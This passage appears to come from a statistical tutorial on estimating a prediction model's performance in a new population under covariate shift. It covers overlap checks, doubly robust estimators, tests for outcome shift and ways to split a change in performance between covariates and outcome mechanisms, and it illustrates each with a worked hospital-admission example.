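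These checks can also conflict. *Impact of a Reminder App on Bladder Filling During Moderately Hypo-Fractionated Radiotherapy* (2026) used weights to compare prostate cancer patients who had the app with earlier patients who did not. No weight exceeded 3.2, but the effective sample sizes were 18.8 and 86.1, and the groups still differed in age, body mass index and cancer risk group after weighting. Trimming, which addresses extreme weights, would not have corrected that imbalance.

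### Finding target cases without source counterparts

An analyst can assess overlap by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and calculating its c statistic. In the hospital example, the c statistic is 0.70. It rises to 0.795 if 1% of source patients are chronically ill, and to 0.80 if none are. The c statistic therefore barely distinguishes poor overlap from no overlap. A value near 0.5 is more reassuring, although a small group of target patients could still lack counterparts in the source data.

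*Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* (2025) used a classifier of this kind to compare a model's development and test samples. The classifier's inputs included the outcomes, which were known in both samples. Without target outcomes, the classifier can use only covariates, so a c statistic near 0.5 does not show whether the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way in both samples.

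The fitted probabilities of belonging to the source give more detail about where overlap fails. Dahabreh and colleagues advise looking for target cases where this probability is near zero, even when the analyst uses no weights. They also recommend applying the source study's entry criteria to the target sample, as Morrison and colleagues did when they selected NHANES respondents.

Unlike the formula above, the measure in *Effective sample size* (2023) applies to individual patients. It is roughly the number of patients identical to a given patient whose outcomes would estimate that patient's risk as precisely as the model does. The study fitted two models to 23,034 American heart attack patients and applied them to 17,796 patients elsewhere. The measure had a similar distribution in both groups for the model with 7 predictors, but low values were more common outside the United States for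 the model with 15. Adding covariates can make the covariate-shift assumption more plausible, but it also makes close matches harder to find.

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) describes the region of overlap with short logical rules that a clinician can read. If the source hospital had treated no chronically ill patients over 80, such a rule could identify the missing group. The target hospital could then limit the estimate to other patients or collect outcomes for that group.

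Passing these checks establishes overlap only for the recorded covariates. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) gives the example of a study of entrepreneurship in northern Uganda whose participants may all have had unusual initiative. If so, less motivated people have no counterparts in the study, whether or not anyone measured initiative. If the source hospital sends all its severe cases elsewhere, and neither it nor the target hospital records severity, overlap appears complete. But the missing patients cause an outcome shift, because chronically ill patients are admitted at different rates in the two hospitals.

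### Residuals of the loss model

A loss model can fit the source well on average but poorly in the target. If it predicts a loss of 0.12 for every hospital patient, the residuals L_i − ĥ(X_i) average zero over the source but 0.060 when weighted towards the target. With 1,000 source patients, the standard error of the weighted average is about 0.007, so chance does not plausibly explain its difference from zero.

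The loss model's residuals must come from cases that the analyst did not use to fit it. If their weighted average is far from zero, the loss model is wrong. An average near zero is weaker evidence that the model is right, because errors in different groups can cancel or the weights may be wrong. Plotting the residuals against each covariate and against the fitted weights can reveal errors that cancel. These plots cannot show whether the model extrapolates correctly to patients unlike any in the source.

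### Disagreement among the three estimators

Two differences between the estimators help to identify which fitted model is wrong:

R̂_DR − R̂_CL = (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i)(L_i − ĥ(X_i)),

R̂_DR − R̂_W = (1/n_Q) Σ ĥ(X_j) − (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i)ĥ(X_i).

The doubly robust estimate differs from the conditional-loss estimate by the weighted average residual. If the loss model is right, this residual is zero apart from chance, whatever the weights, so a larger difference is evidence against the loss model. The doubly robust estimate differs from the weighting estimate by a term that measures whether the weights balance the predicted loss. That term is zero apart from chance if the weights are right, whatever the loss model, so a larger difference is evidence against the weights.

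Comparing only the two simple estimators is not enough. In the earlier example, where every weight was 1.5 and every predicted loss was 0.18, both estimators gave 0.180, but the doubly robust estimate was 0.090. Because it differs from both simple estimates, both fitted models must be wrong, and double robustness offers no protection.

The analyst should bootstrap the difference between two estimates to judge whether it is due to chance. The lung cancer estimates of 0.052 from weighting and 0.049 from the doubly robust estimator use the same trial participants, so their separate standard errors are not enough to determine how much the difference varies.

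In the coronary surgery study, Dahabreh and colleagues estimated the ten-year risk of death after surgery among patients who had declined to join the trial. The estimate was 18.9% from the outcome model, 18.2% from weighting and 18.7% from the standard doubly robust estimator. They concluded that the choice of model did not drive the findings. They drew no conclusion about whether outcomes depended on covariates in the same way in both groups.

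The table compares the checks when a fitted model is wrong and when the only problem is outcome shift, with an admission rate of 0.6 among chronically ill target patients.

| | Both models right | Weights all 1 | Losses all 0.12 | Both models wrong | Outcome shift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically ill share of weighted source (target 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Effective sample size | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
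| Doubly robust minus weighting | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust minus conditional-loss | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| Target risk | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.204 |

When both models leave out chronic illness, the estimates agree but are wrong, and the imbalance reveals the problem. Under outcome shift, every check gives the same result as when nothing is wrong. All three estimators give 0.180, although the target risk is 0.204.

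### Tests for a change in covariates

Software for monitoring models often tests whether new inputs have the same distribution as old ones. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for image classifiers. It measures how far each image's pattern of activity inside a neural network is from the average pattern for each class, then uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to compare these distances between old and new images. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0.4 for chronic illness in the hospital example.

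Arnal and colleagues call this detecting covariate shift, but they assume, without testing, that the outcome mechanism has not changed. The test uses only covariates, so it gives the same result whether chronically ill target patients have an admission rate of 0.4 or 0.6. A positive result shows that the source risk may need adjusting, but not whether the adjustment will be right.

Finding no change in the covariates does not support the assumption either. Suppose 20% of patients are chronically ill in both hospitals, but their admission rate is 0.6 in the target. The covariates have not changed, but the estimate is 0.120 and the target risk is 0.128.

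Covariate differences may still give some indication of how large an outcome shift could be. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024, *Beyond Reweighting*) found that outcome shifts were typically no larger than covariate shifts in data from laboratories repeating the same psychology experiments. They warn that this may not hold when studies recruit differently, for example when one uses students and another uses middle-aged people.

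### Comparing with a known outcome rate

Published statistics sometimes give the overall outcome rate in the target. The analyst can compare it with the rate that the source data predict. As *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the predicted rate is the average of the source's outcome rates over the target's covariates:

(1/n_Q) Σ r̂_P(X_j).

In the hospital example, the calculated rate is 0.28. If the rate in hospital statistics is 0.40, the difference is more than five standard errors with 1,000 patients in each sample. The calculation uses r̂_P rather than the prediction model f because f could have the wrong average even in the source.

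Before attributing such a gap to outcome shift, the analyst has to rule out a wrong outcome model and a difference in what the two rates measure. For example, the statistics might count repeat admissions or cover a different year or group of patients. Even if outcome shift is the cause, the overall rate does not show which patients have more admissions, so an exponential tilt fitted to it can still give the wrong risk.

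If the rates agree, there has been no general rise or fall in outcomes, but outcomes may have risen in some groups and fallen in others. For example, if the admission rate is 0.175 for patients without a chronic illness and 0.35 for those with one, the overall rate is still 0.28, but the target risk is 0.198. Without further assumptions, a rate of 0.28 is compatible with any target risk from 0.156 to 0.324. Rates by age or diagnosis are therefore much more useful than one overall rate.

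### Mock targets

If the source data come from several hospitals or years, the analyst can treat each in turn as a mock target. The analyst hides its outcomes, estimates the model's error there from the remaining data, and compares the estimate with the error calculated from the hidden outcomes. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) similarly tested a model for patients with a brain haemorrhage, leaving out one study or registry at a time. Dividing the data this way preserves real differences in place, period and study design, which a random split would average out.

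Morrison and colleagues divided the lung cancer trial artificially, which kept the outcome mechanism the same, so their test could reveal estimation errors but not outcome shift. An analyst can use both artificial groups and real hospitals as mock targets. If the estimates are accurate for the artificial groups but not for hospitals with similar covariate differences, outcome shift is the likely reason. The analyst can then check the hidden outcomes to see whether patients with the same covariates have different outcome rates in different hospitals.

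Jin and colleagues used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites to predict each site's result, usually a treatment effect, from another site's, after adjusting for covariates such as age, gender and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the target site's result less often than they should have. Coverage was sometimes lower than without adjustment, because the intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. The study predicted treatment effects rather than prediction errors, but the laboratories had followed the same protocol as closely as they could.

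El-Hay and colleagues tested whether reweighting the data from one health database could reproduce a model's performance in another. They used five American databases as mock targets for models that predict five outcomes, such as seizures and fractures, in people with depression. Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate. Estimates of the c statistic were usually better than assuming no change for models with 84 medical-history covariates as well as age and sex, but sometimes worse for models with only age and sex. In some of these worse cases, the overlap checks had blocked any estimate for the larger model, so age and sex alone had missed an important difference between the databases.

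This success is weak evidence for the covariate-shift assumption. The method matches summary statistics split by outcome, so it uses information about target outcomes that a covariate-shift estimator does not have. The outcomes were also rare, affecting fewer than 5% of patients in every database. When outcomes are this rare, the Brier score of a reasonable model is close to the outcome rate, so a small absolute error is easy to achieve. In a later benchmark, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover reported that 95% of errors were no larger than 0.0002 for the Brier score and 0.07 for the scaled Brier score, which measures improvement over predicting the same rate for everyone.

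Accurate estimates for several mock targets support using the method in another population that resembles them. They give weaker support for using it on a target that differs in some new way, such as a country where nobody has screening scans. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that we should expect performance to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) adds that the available data are often too few or too similar to predict performance in a different setting. When the estimates for the mock targets are wrong, the analyst can use the size of the errors to widen the confidence interval for the new target, as Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues do.

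### Early and proxy outcomes

A target hospital may have three months of admissions data long before it has a full year's. Suppose that 40% of chronically ill patients at the source are admitted within a year, and that a quarter of these admissions occur in the first three months, so 10% of the patients are admitted in that time. If 15% are admitted in the first three months at the target, and admissions are spread over the year in the same way, the yearly rate there would be 60% instead of 40%.

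Early outcomes are less common, so they provide a weaker test. With 200 chronically ill patients in the source and 600 in the target, the difference between early rates of 10% and 15% is about two standard errors, while the difference between yearly rates of 40% and 60% would be five.

The interpretation also depends on how the early outcome relates to the final one. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) uses an early or easily measured outcome from one study to help test a treatment in another. It must assume that certain relationships between this outcome and the final one are the same in both studies, and it calls its assumptions "strong" and "untestable". In the hospital example, a higher three-month rate could mean that the target admits the same patients sooner while the yearly rate stays the same. Even if the three-month rates are equal, home visits that begin in the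 fourth month could make the yearly rates differ.

### Looking for omitted covariates

Clinicians can often name factors that affect the outcome but are missing from X. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists standards of care, intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biological factors as possible causes of outcome shift between medical centres. An omitted factor causes bias only if, among patients with the same X, it affects the outcome and its distribution differs between the populations.

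If the source records the factor but the target does not, source data can show how strongly it affects the outcome. In the earlier example, the admission rate among chronically ill patients was 0.7 for severe illness and 0.3 for mild illness. If the share with severe illness is higher in the target by an amount d, the estimate is too low by

0.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.3) × d = 0.048d.

Even if all chronically ill target patients had severe illness, compared with a quarter in the source, the error would be only 0.036. A hospital that would accept a Brier score of up to 0.25 could then ignore severity, provided severity has the same effect in both populations. If severity made no difference to admissions in the source, the hospital would have less reason to collect it in the target.

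Dahabreh and colleagues suggest drawing causal diagrams to organise this kind of reasoning. They also note that trials and target samples from separate sources often have few covariates in common, which makes an important omission more likely. An omitted factor may exist even if no one has thought of it. A known difference can outweigh good results from every statistical check. In the lung cancer evaluation, trial participants received CT scans and most of the target population did not, which would remain a concern even with perfect balance and complete agreement among the estimators.

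## Tests of the assumption with some target outcomes

If the target hospital can collect outcomes for some of its patients, the analyst can test the covariate-shift assumption directly. The hypothesis is that Q(y | x) = P(y | x) at every x that occurs in both populations.

An ordinary two-sample test compares covariates and outcomes together, so it may reject solely because the covariates differ, as Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*. In the hospital example, chronically ill patients who need admission make up 8% of the source and 24% of the target, even if the admission rate among the chronically ill is 0.4 in both.

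If the only covariate is whether a patient is chronically ill, the analyst can compare source and target admission rates among the chronically ill, and then among everyone else. Few patients match exactly when there are dozens of covariates, and the available tests differ mainly in how they handle the lack of exact matches.

### A rank test with density-ratio weights

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, adapted a method for constructing prediction sets. Their test gives each case a score, ideally the probability of its outcome in the source divided by the probability in the target:

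V(x, y) = P(y | x) / Q(y | x).

If chronically ill patients have an admission rate of 0.4 in the source and 0.6 in the target, V is 0.67 for those who need admission and 1.5 for those who do not. V is 1 for patients without a chronic illness. Low scores are therefore more common in the target than among source patients with the same covariates.

The analyst first divides both labelled samples in two. The first part serves to train two classifiers that distinguish source cases from target cases, one from the covariates alone and one from the covariates and the outcome. The first classifier's odds give the density ratio ŵ, and dividing one classifier's odds by the other's gives the score. The rest of the test uses the second part of the data:

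1. Take one target case and a batch of m source cases.
2. Give each of these m + 1 cases a share of the total weight in proportion to ŵ(x).
3. Add up the shares of the source cases that score lower than the target case, plus a random fraction of the shares of tied cases, including the target case itself. Call the total U.
4. Repeat for K target cases, with a new batch of source cases each time, and calculate T = √(12K) × (0.5 − average U).
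5. Reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if T is above 1.645.

The weights remove the effect of the covariates. If the hypothesis is true, any of the m + 1 cases could have been the one from the target, with a probability proportional to its density ratio. U is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. Under outcome shift, its mean is less than 0.5. In the hospital example, with exact scores and weights and large batches, the mean is 0.416, and detecting the shift 80% of the time takes about 72 target cases. It takes more target cases if the scores have to be fitted.

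Wrong weights cause false alarms, while wrong scores only make the test less powerful. Hu and Lei ran simulations with five covariates in which the hypothesis was true. With weights from a logistic regression of the right form, the test rejected in 4% to 7% of runs. With weights from a random forest, it rejected in 10% of runs with 200 labelled target cases and batches of 5, and in every run with 5,000 cases and batches of 50. The forest's weights improved with more data, but the test's sensitivity to the remaining error grew faster.

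The choice of weight model can also reverse the test result on real data. Hu and Lei divided 1,503 NASA measurements of aerofoil noise into two groups by air speed, then removed air speed from the covariates. The p-value was 0.003 or less with logistic regression and between 0.29 and 0.50 with a neural network. Hu and Lei trusted the network more because it was better at distinguishing the groups on new data. But removing a covariate that affects noise could create an outcome shift, so it is unclear which result is right.

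### Correcting for errors in the weights

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, made the test less sensitive to the weights. They compare every source case with every target case and calculate

θ̂ = (1/(n_P n_Q)) Σ ŵ(X_i) × 1[source case i scores lower than target case j],

summing over all pairs and breaking ties at random. Its expected value is 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and the weights are right.

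Suppose the hypothesis is true, with admission rates of 0.1 and 0.4 in both hospitals, but every fitted weight is 1. If the fitted score is lower for patients who need admission, the expected value is 0.44. The analyst would mistake the target's larger share of chronically ill patients for an outcome shift.

To correct this, let α(x) be the probability that a source case with covariates x scores lower than a randomly chosen target case. Chen and Lei add the average of α̂ over the target and subtract its weighted average over the source. The bias is then

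E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(α(X) − α̂(X))],

which has the same form as the doubly robust estimator's bias, with a comparison of scores in place of the loss. In the example, α is 0.41 for patients without a chronic illness and 0.56 for those with one. It averages 0.50 over the target and 0.44 over the unweighted source, so the correction adds 0.06 and restores the value of 0.50.

In a simulation with 500 covariates, Chen and Lei used between 250 and 2,000 cases per population for the final calculation and twice as many to fit the scores. As the samples grew, the uncorrected test's false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 25%, and the corrected test's fell from 15% to 8%. The correction helps a great deal, but the test is still unreliable with many covariates and few cases. With five covariates, the uncorrected test was too conservative. It rejected a true hypothesis in only 1% to 2% of runs, and with 250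 cases it detected a real shift in 32% of runs, compared with 64% for the corrected test.

### Comparing cases with similar covariates

*A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) avoids the density ratio by comparing source and target cases with similar covariates. Its main measure is the energy distance. At a given x, this is twice the average gap between a source outcome and a target outcome, minus both the average gap between two source outcomes and the average gap between two target outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals 2(r_P(x) − r_Q(x))², which is 0.08 for the chronically ill patients in the example. A second version compares outcomes using a kernel, a function that gives high values to similar cases.

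To find out how large the measure could be by chance, the analyst repeatedly replaces each outcome with the outcome of a case drawn at random from those in either sample that have similar covariates. This makes the hypothesis approximately true in the resampled data.

The method assumes that the distributions vary smoothly with the covariates. In simulations with one covariate and 100 cases per group, both versions had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6% and detected 28% to 96% of shifts, depending on the type of shift. With four or more covariates, close matches are so scarce that the bias from treating similar cases as identical does not become negligible relative to chance variation.

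### Predicting the population from the outcome

Under covariate shift, once the covariates are known, a person's outcome gives no further information about which population the person came from. Statisticians call this conditional independence and have many tests for it, but those tests treat the number of cases from each population as random, while analysts usually fix both sample sizes. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) solves this by drawing two sample sizes at random and discarding a few cases to match them. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the paper's settings discard about 5% of the data.

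One such test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts the outcome and the population (source or target) from the covariates, multiplies the two prediction errors and checks whether the products average to zero. It works only if the predictions are accurate enough, and it can miss shifts in opposite directions because they offset each other in the average. If one group's admission rate rises to 0.6 in the target and the other's falls from 0.1 to 0.025, the average product is only a third as large as it would be if the second rate had stayed at 0.1, although more patients have a changed rate.

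Lee and colleagues compared a dozen tests in simulations with ten covariates and a sample size of 2,000. The shift changed the average outcome. In the first setting, the populations' averages differed on four covariates, and some cases needed extreme weights. In the second, every covariate stayed within a narrow range, which kept the weights moderate. The weighted kernel test in the table compares all pairs of cases after weighting the sample from one population to match the other's covariates.

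| Test | False alarms, extreme weights | Shifts detected, extreme weights | Shifts detected, moderate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei's rank test | 3% | 69% | 100% |
| Chen and Lei's corrected test | 6% | 67% | 99% |
| Energy distance, later version | 6% | 52% | 99% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 4% | 70% | 93% |
| Weighted kernel test | 7% | 9% | 100% |

The correction made little difference, probably because the weights came from a logistic regression of the right form. The weighted kernel test multiplies the weights of two cases, which may explain why extreme weights affected it most. No test was best in every simulation. For example, the generalised covariance measure lost power when the outcomes were much more variable.

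Zhu and Zhao's test uses flow matching, a way of training generative models. The analyst mixes each outcome with random noise in varying proportions. A neural network then learns the average direction from the noise to the outcome, given the mixture and the covariates. Under certain smoothness conditions, two populations have the same outcome mechanism exactly when these average directions are the same. The test fits one network to the directions in the pooled data and another to predict which population each observation came from. It then multiplies the two networks' errors and checks whether the products average to zero in every region of the data, so opposite shifts in different regions cannot cancel out.

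Zhu and Zhao's theory assumes continuous covariates and requires the product of the two networks' errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. In simulations with 2,000 cases per population, their test's false-alarm rate was between 5% and 6%. When the outcomes' standard deviation doubled but their average stayed the same, Zhu and Zhao's test detected the shift in every run with five covariates. Hu and Lei's test with linear logistic regression detected it in only 6% of runs, because a linear classifier cannot represent a change in spread. With 100 covariates, the populations barely overlapped, and that version of Hu and Lei's test had a false-alarm rate of 47%.

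*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures the size of the outcome shift instead of testing whether there is one. Two classifiers predict which population a case came from, one using the covariates alone and the other using the covariates and the outcome. The measure is the first classifier's logarithmic loss on new cases minus the second's. With ideal classifiers, it is zero under covariate shift and at most ln 2, about 0.69.

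In the hospital example, the measure is only 0.006 when the chronically ill patients' admission rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which is so small that classifier errors can easily hide or imitate it. Oda proves that the measure can be too high by at most the first classifier's excess loss over the best possible classifier, and too low by at most the second's. An excess loss of 0.01 in the first classifier could therefore produce a false signal larger than the real one. Of ten methods tested on 202 pairs of datasets, only this measure and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity perfectly separated changes in the outcome mechanism from changes in the covariates alone.

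### Why no test detects every shift

All these tests need assumptions beyond random sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the covariates and outcomes are continuous, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% under every possible shared mechanism has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular outcome shift, which is no better than rejecting at random.

Suppose that the only covariate is a patient's exact age, so no target patient is exactly as old as any source patient. Even if the target patients have worse outcomes, both populations could share a mechanism in which risk jumps up and down between neighbouring ages and happens to be high at the target patients' ages. Such a mechanism is medically absurd, but a test that has to allow for it can never show that the difference in outcomes is due to an outcome shift.

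A useful test must rule out such mechanisms. Yan and Zhang rule them out by assuming smoothness, and the other tests do it by assuming that the fitted models approach the true functions. So a good false-alarm rate in simulations is evidence only about mechanisms like the simulated ones. The theorem does not apply to the hospital example, because chronic illness takes only two values there and many patients match exactly.

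### Patients with no counterpart in the source

Most of these tests also assume that the same covariate patterns occur in both populations. If the source contains no chronically ill patients, the hypothesis has no meaning for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source distribution is then compatible with any outcome rate for these patients (x = 1). The average difference in outcome rates over the target, a common measure of outcome shift, is therefore undefined. If chronically ill target patients have an admission rate of 0.6, they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.36 to that average, depending on the source rate we assume.

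Chen and Xia propose a measure that is always defined. They pair source cases with target cases to keep covariate differences small, then compare the outcome distributions within pairs. But without close matches, the measure also includes the covariates' effect on the outcome. If every source patient is free of chronic illness, 60% of the pairs match a source patient with an admission rate of 0.1 to a chronically ill target patient. If those target patients have a rate of 0.4, as in the original source, these pairs add 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.18 to the measure, although nothing suggests that the mechanism has changed.

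Oda's measure has the opposite problem, because it is zero when the populations share no covariate patterns. More generally, the measure's maximum falls as the covariates alone better identify the population, so a small value is inconclusive when overlap is poor. The target risk is still well defined in all these cases, and the analyst can estimate it directly from the target outcomes.

### Differences in outcomes, losses and risk

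An analyst with some target outcomes could ask whether the outcome distributions differ, whether the model's expected losses differ at some x, or whether the estimated target risk is wrong. These questions can have different answers.

Outcomes can change without changing the expected loss. For example, under the Brier score this happens for patients whose prediction is exactly 0.5. For continuous outcomes, the expected squared error depends only on the mean and variance, so a change in the distribution that preserves both has no effect. But a test that compares only average outcomes can miss a change in spread that greatly increases the loss.

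Expected losses can also change while the target risk stays the same, as in the earlier example where admission rates of 0.025 and 0.6 cancelled out. In that case, a test of the outcome mechanism should reject, but a test of the risk estimate should not.

The questions also require different amounts of data. To detect a difference Δ in an average 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test, the analyst needs about

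n = (2.8 σ/Δ)²

cases, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation and 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. Suppose the chronically ill patients' admission rate is 0.6 in the target and the analyst knows the source quantities exactly. The error in the risk estimate is 0.024 and the target losses have a standard deviation of 0.194, so detecting the error takes about 510 labelled target cases. The admission rate among the chronically ill has risen by 0.2, and the standard deviation of a single outcome there is 0.49. Detecting that change takes about 47 chronically ill patients, or 78 target patients in all.

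The risk is harder to test because much of the variation in losses comes from patients without a chronic illness. Their admission rate has not changed, but their losses are 0.81 if they are admitted and 0.01 if they are not. Comparing each patient's loss with the expected loss for their group, instead of the overall average with 0.180, removes the variation between groups and reduces the number needed from 510 to about 400.

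In practice, the source quantities are also uncertain. If they come from 1,000 source patients and the covariate-shift estimate uses 1,000 other target patients, the 510 rises to about 950, and the 78 for the admission rate rises to about 103.

The smaller numbers apply only if the analyst looks in the right group. With many covariates, the analyst may not know where the outcome rate has changed, and testing many groups requires a stricter threshold for each. The analyst does not need to know this to test the risk estimate. This test also avoids the theorem of Lee and colleagues, because it compares a single average without matching patients on covariates. However, it requires the labelled patients to be a random sample of the target, and patients whose doctors happened to order a medical test may not be a random sample.

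### Equivalence tests

A test that does not reject the assumption does not show that it is true. With 30 labelled target patients, about 18 would be chronically ill, and the analyst would miss the rise in their admission rate from 0.4 to 0.6 nearly 60% of the time. With 100 labelled patients, a test of the risk estimate would miss the error of 0.024 about three times in four. Poor overlap makes this problem worse, and under it the weighted kernel test missed 91% of shifts. An analyst who uses the covariate-shift estimate whenever a test does not reject the assumption is therefore most likely to use it when there is little evidence either way.

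In very large samples, a test can reject the assumption because of a difference too small to matter. With about 19,000 chronically ill target patients, the analyst would usually detect a one-percentage-point change in their admission rate, even though it changes the target risk by only 0.0012.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that the estimate is accurate. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable error. The null hypothesis is that the error is at least that large in either direction. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects it if the 90% confidence interval for the error lies entirely within the margin. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a lack of data alone cannot lead the analyst to declare the estimate accurate.

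Suppose the hospital would accept an error of up to 0.02 in the estimated Brier score, and 500 labelled target patients have an average loss of 0.185. If we again ignore the uncertainty in the estimate of 0.180, the difference is 0.005, with a 90% interval from about −0.009 to 0.019. The analyst can conclude that the estimate is accurate to within 0.02, but not to within 0.01. If the estimate is exactly right, an 80% chance of showing that it is accurate to within 0.02 requires about 730 labelled patients, and the same chance of showing that it is accurate to within 0.01 requires about 2,900.

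The margin should depend on the hospital's decision, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the outcomes. The conclusion applies only to the model and loss the analyst tested. For example, with admission rates of 0.025 and 0.6 in the target, a large enough sample would show that the estimate of 0.180 is accurate for the hospital's model. But the same shift makes the covariate-shift estimate 0.061 too low for a rule that predicts 0.16 for everyone.

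## How far outcome mechanisms differ in real data

An analyst who has outcomes from both populations can test for outcome shift and measure how much of a change in performance came from it and how much from the covariates. Researchers have split performance changes this way for well over a hundred pairs of populations, and the results give a rough idea of how often the covariate-shift assumption fails in practice.

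### Splitting a change in performance

Suppose again that chronically ill patients have an admission rate of 0.6 in the target. The hospital model's Brier score is then 0.120 in the source and 0.204 in the target, a difference of 0.084. The simplest split changes the covariates first and the outcome mechanism afterwards:

R_Q − R_P = (E_Q[h_P(X)] − E_P[h_P(X)]) + E_Q[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)].

The covariate part is 0.180 − 0.120 = 0.060. The outcome part is 0.204 − 0.180 = 0.024, and the covariate-shift estimate is too low by this amount.

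This split requires a source loss for every kind of target patient, so it fails if the source has no chronically ill patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing the two outcome mechanisms only on a shared population, S. They give it the density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only for covariate patterns that are common in both populations. The difference in risk then has three parts:

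R_Q − R_P = (E_S[h_P(X)] − E_P[h_P(X)]) + E_S[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)] + (E_Q[h_Q(X)] − E_S[h_Q(X)]).

In the hospital example, 36% of the shared population is chronically ill, between the source's 20% and the target's 60%.

| Step | Average loss before | Average loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to shared population, with source outcome rates | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| Source to target outcome rates, in the shared population | 0.144 | 0.158 | 0.014 |
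| Shared to target population, with target outcome rates | 0.158 | 0.204 | 0.046 |

Nobody can sample from the shared population directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight both samples to resemble it. They train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients by their covariates. If the samples are the same size, each source patient's weight is the probability that someone with those covariates belongs to the target, and each target patient's weight is the probability that such a person belongs to the source. A chronically ill patient gets a weight of 0.75 in the source sample and 0.25 in the target.

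These weights never exceed 1, which keeps the estimates stable when overlap is poor. If only 1% of source patients are chronically ill, each counts about 3.4 times as much as a source patient without chronic illness. If the density ratio were used as the weight, each would count about 150 times as much.

But the shared population then contains few of the patients whose outcomes changed. With 1% chronic illness in the source, only 3% of the shared population is chronically ill, and the outcome part is 0.001, yet the covariate-shift estimate is 0.024 too low. Nearly all of that error is in the last step, from the shared population to the target. That step counts as a covariate effect even though it uses the target's outcome rates. A covariate-shift estimate can therefore be inaccurate even when the outcome part is small.

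### Predicting employment in Maryland

Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method with a model that uses 2018 American census data to predict whether someone has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland, where they applied it.

| Step | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to shared population | 0.78 | 0.66 |
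| Change in outcome mechanism | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Shared population to Maryland | 1.35 | 0.68 |

Outcome shift accounts for about three quarters of the drop. The researchers created this shift deliberately by leaving education out of the covariates. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same remaining covariates had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, which required no outcomes from Maryland, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

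In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied to the general population. Accuracy fell by about 17 points. Almost all of the drop came in the step from the shared population to the general one, and the part attributed to different outcome mechanisms was −0.01 points. This is expected because the two groups differed only in age. But an analyst who did not know how the data arose could not conclude that the covariate-shift assumption held for older people, because the shared population contains nobody over 25.

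### Which variables and which patients

A split into two or three parts does not show which covariates matter. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) divide the covariates into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. They then replace the source's distribution with the target's in three steps, starting with the baseline variables, then the other covariates given the baseline ones, and finally the outcome given all the covariates. The outcome part is averaged over the target's covariates, so it equals the error of the covariate-shift estimate. They estimate each part with doubly robust formulas.

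They then divide the covariate and outcome parts among individual variables. For each set of variables, they measure how well a shift involving only that set would reproduce the changes in performance across different kinds of patients. A variable's importance is its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it to every possible set of the other variables.

One model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for a hospital's general patients and 53% for its heart failure patients. Most of the drop came from differences in the covariates, so a covariate-shift estimate would have predicted most of it. Nearly every covariate had a different average in the two groups, but two diagnoses, both related to drugs or substance use, contributed most to the covariate-related drop. The data came from a single hospital, which may be one reason why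 outcome shift contributed less.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where admission rates of 0.025 and 0.6 cancelled out. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for groups whose losses rise sharply even if the average changes little. The analyst chooses a minimum group size and a minimum loss of performance, then uses part of the data to find a group that seems to exceed both and the rest to test whether the loss is real. If it is, the analyst tests whether a shift in a few variables could explain it.

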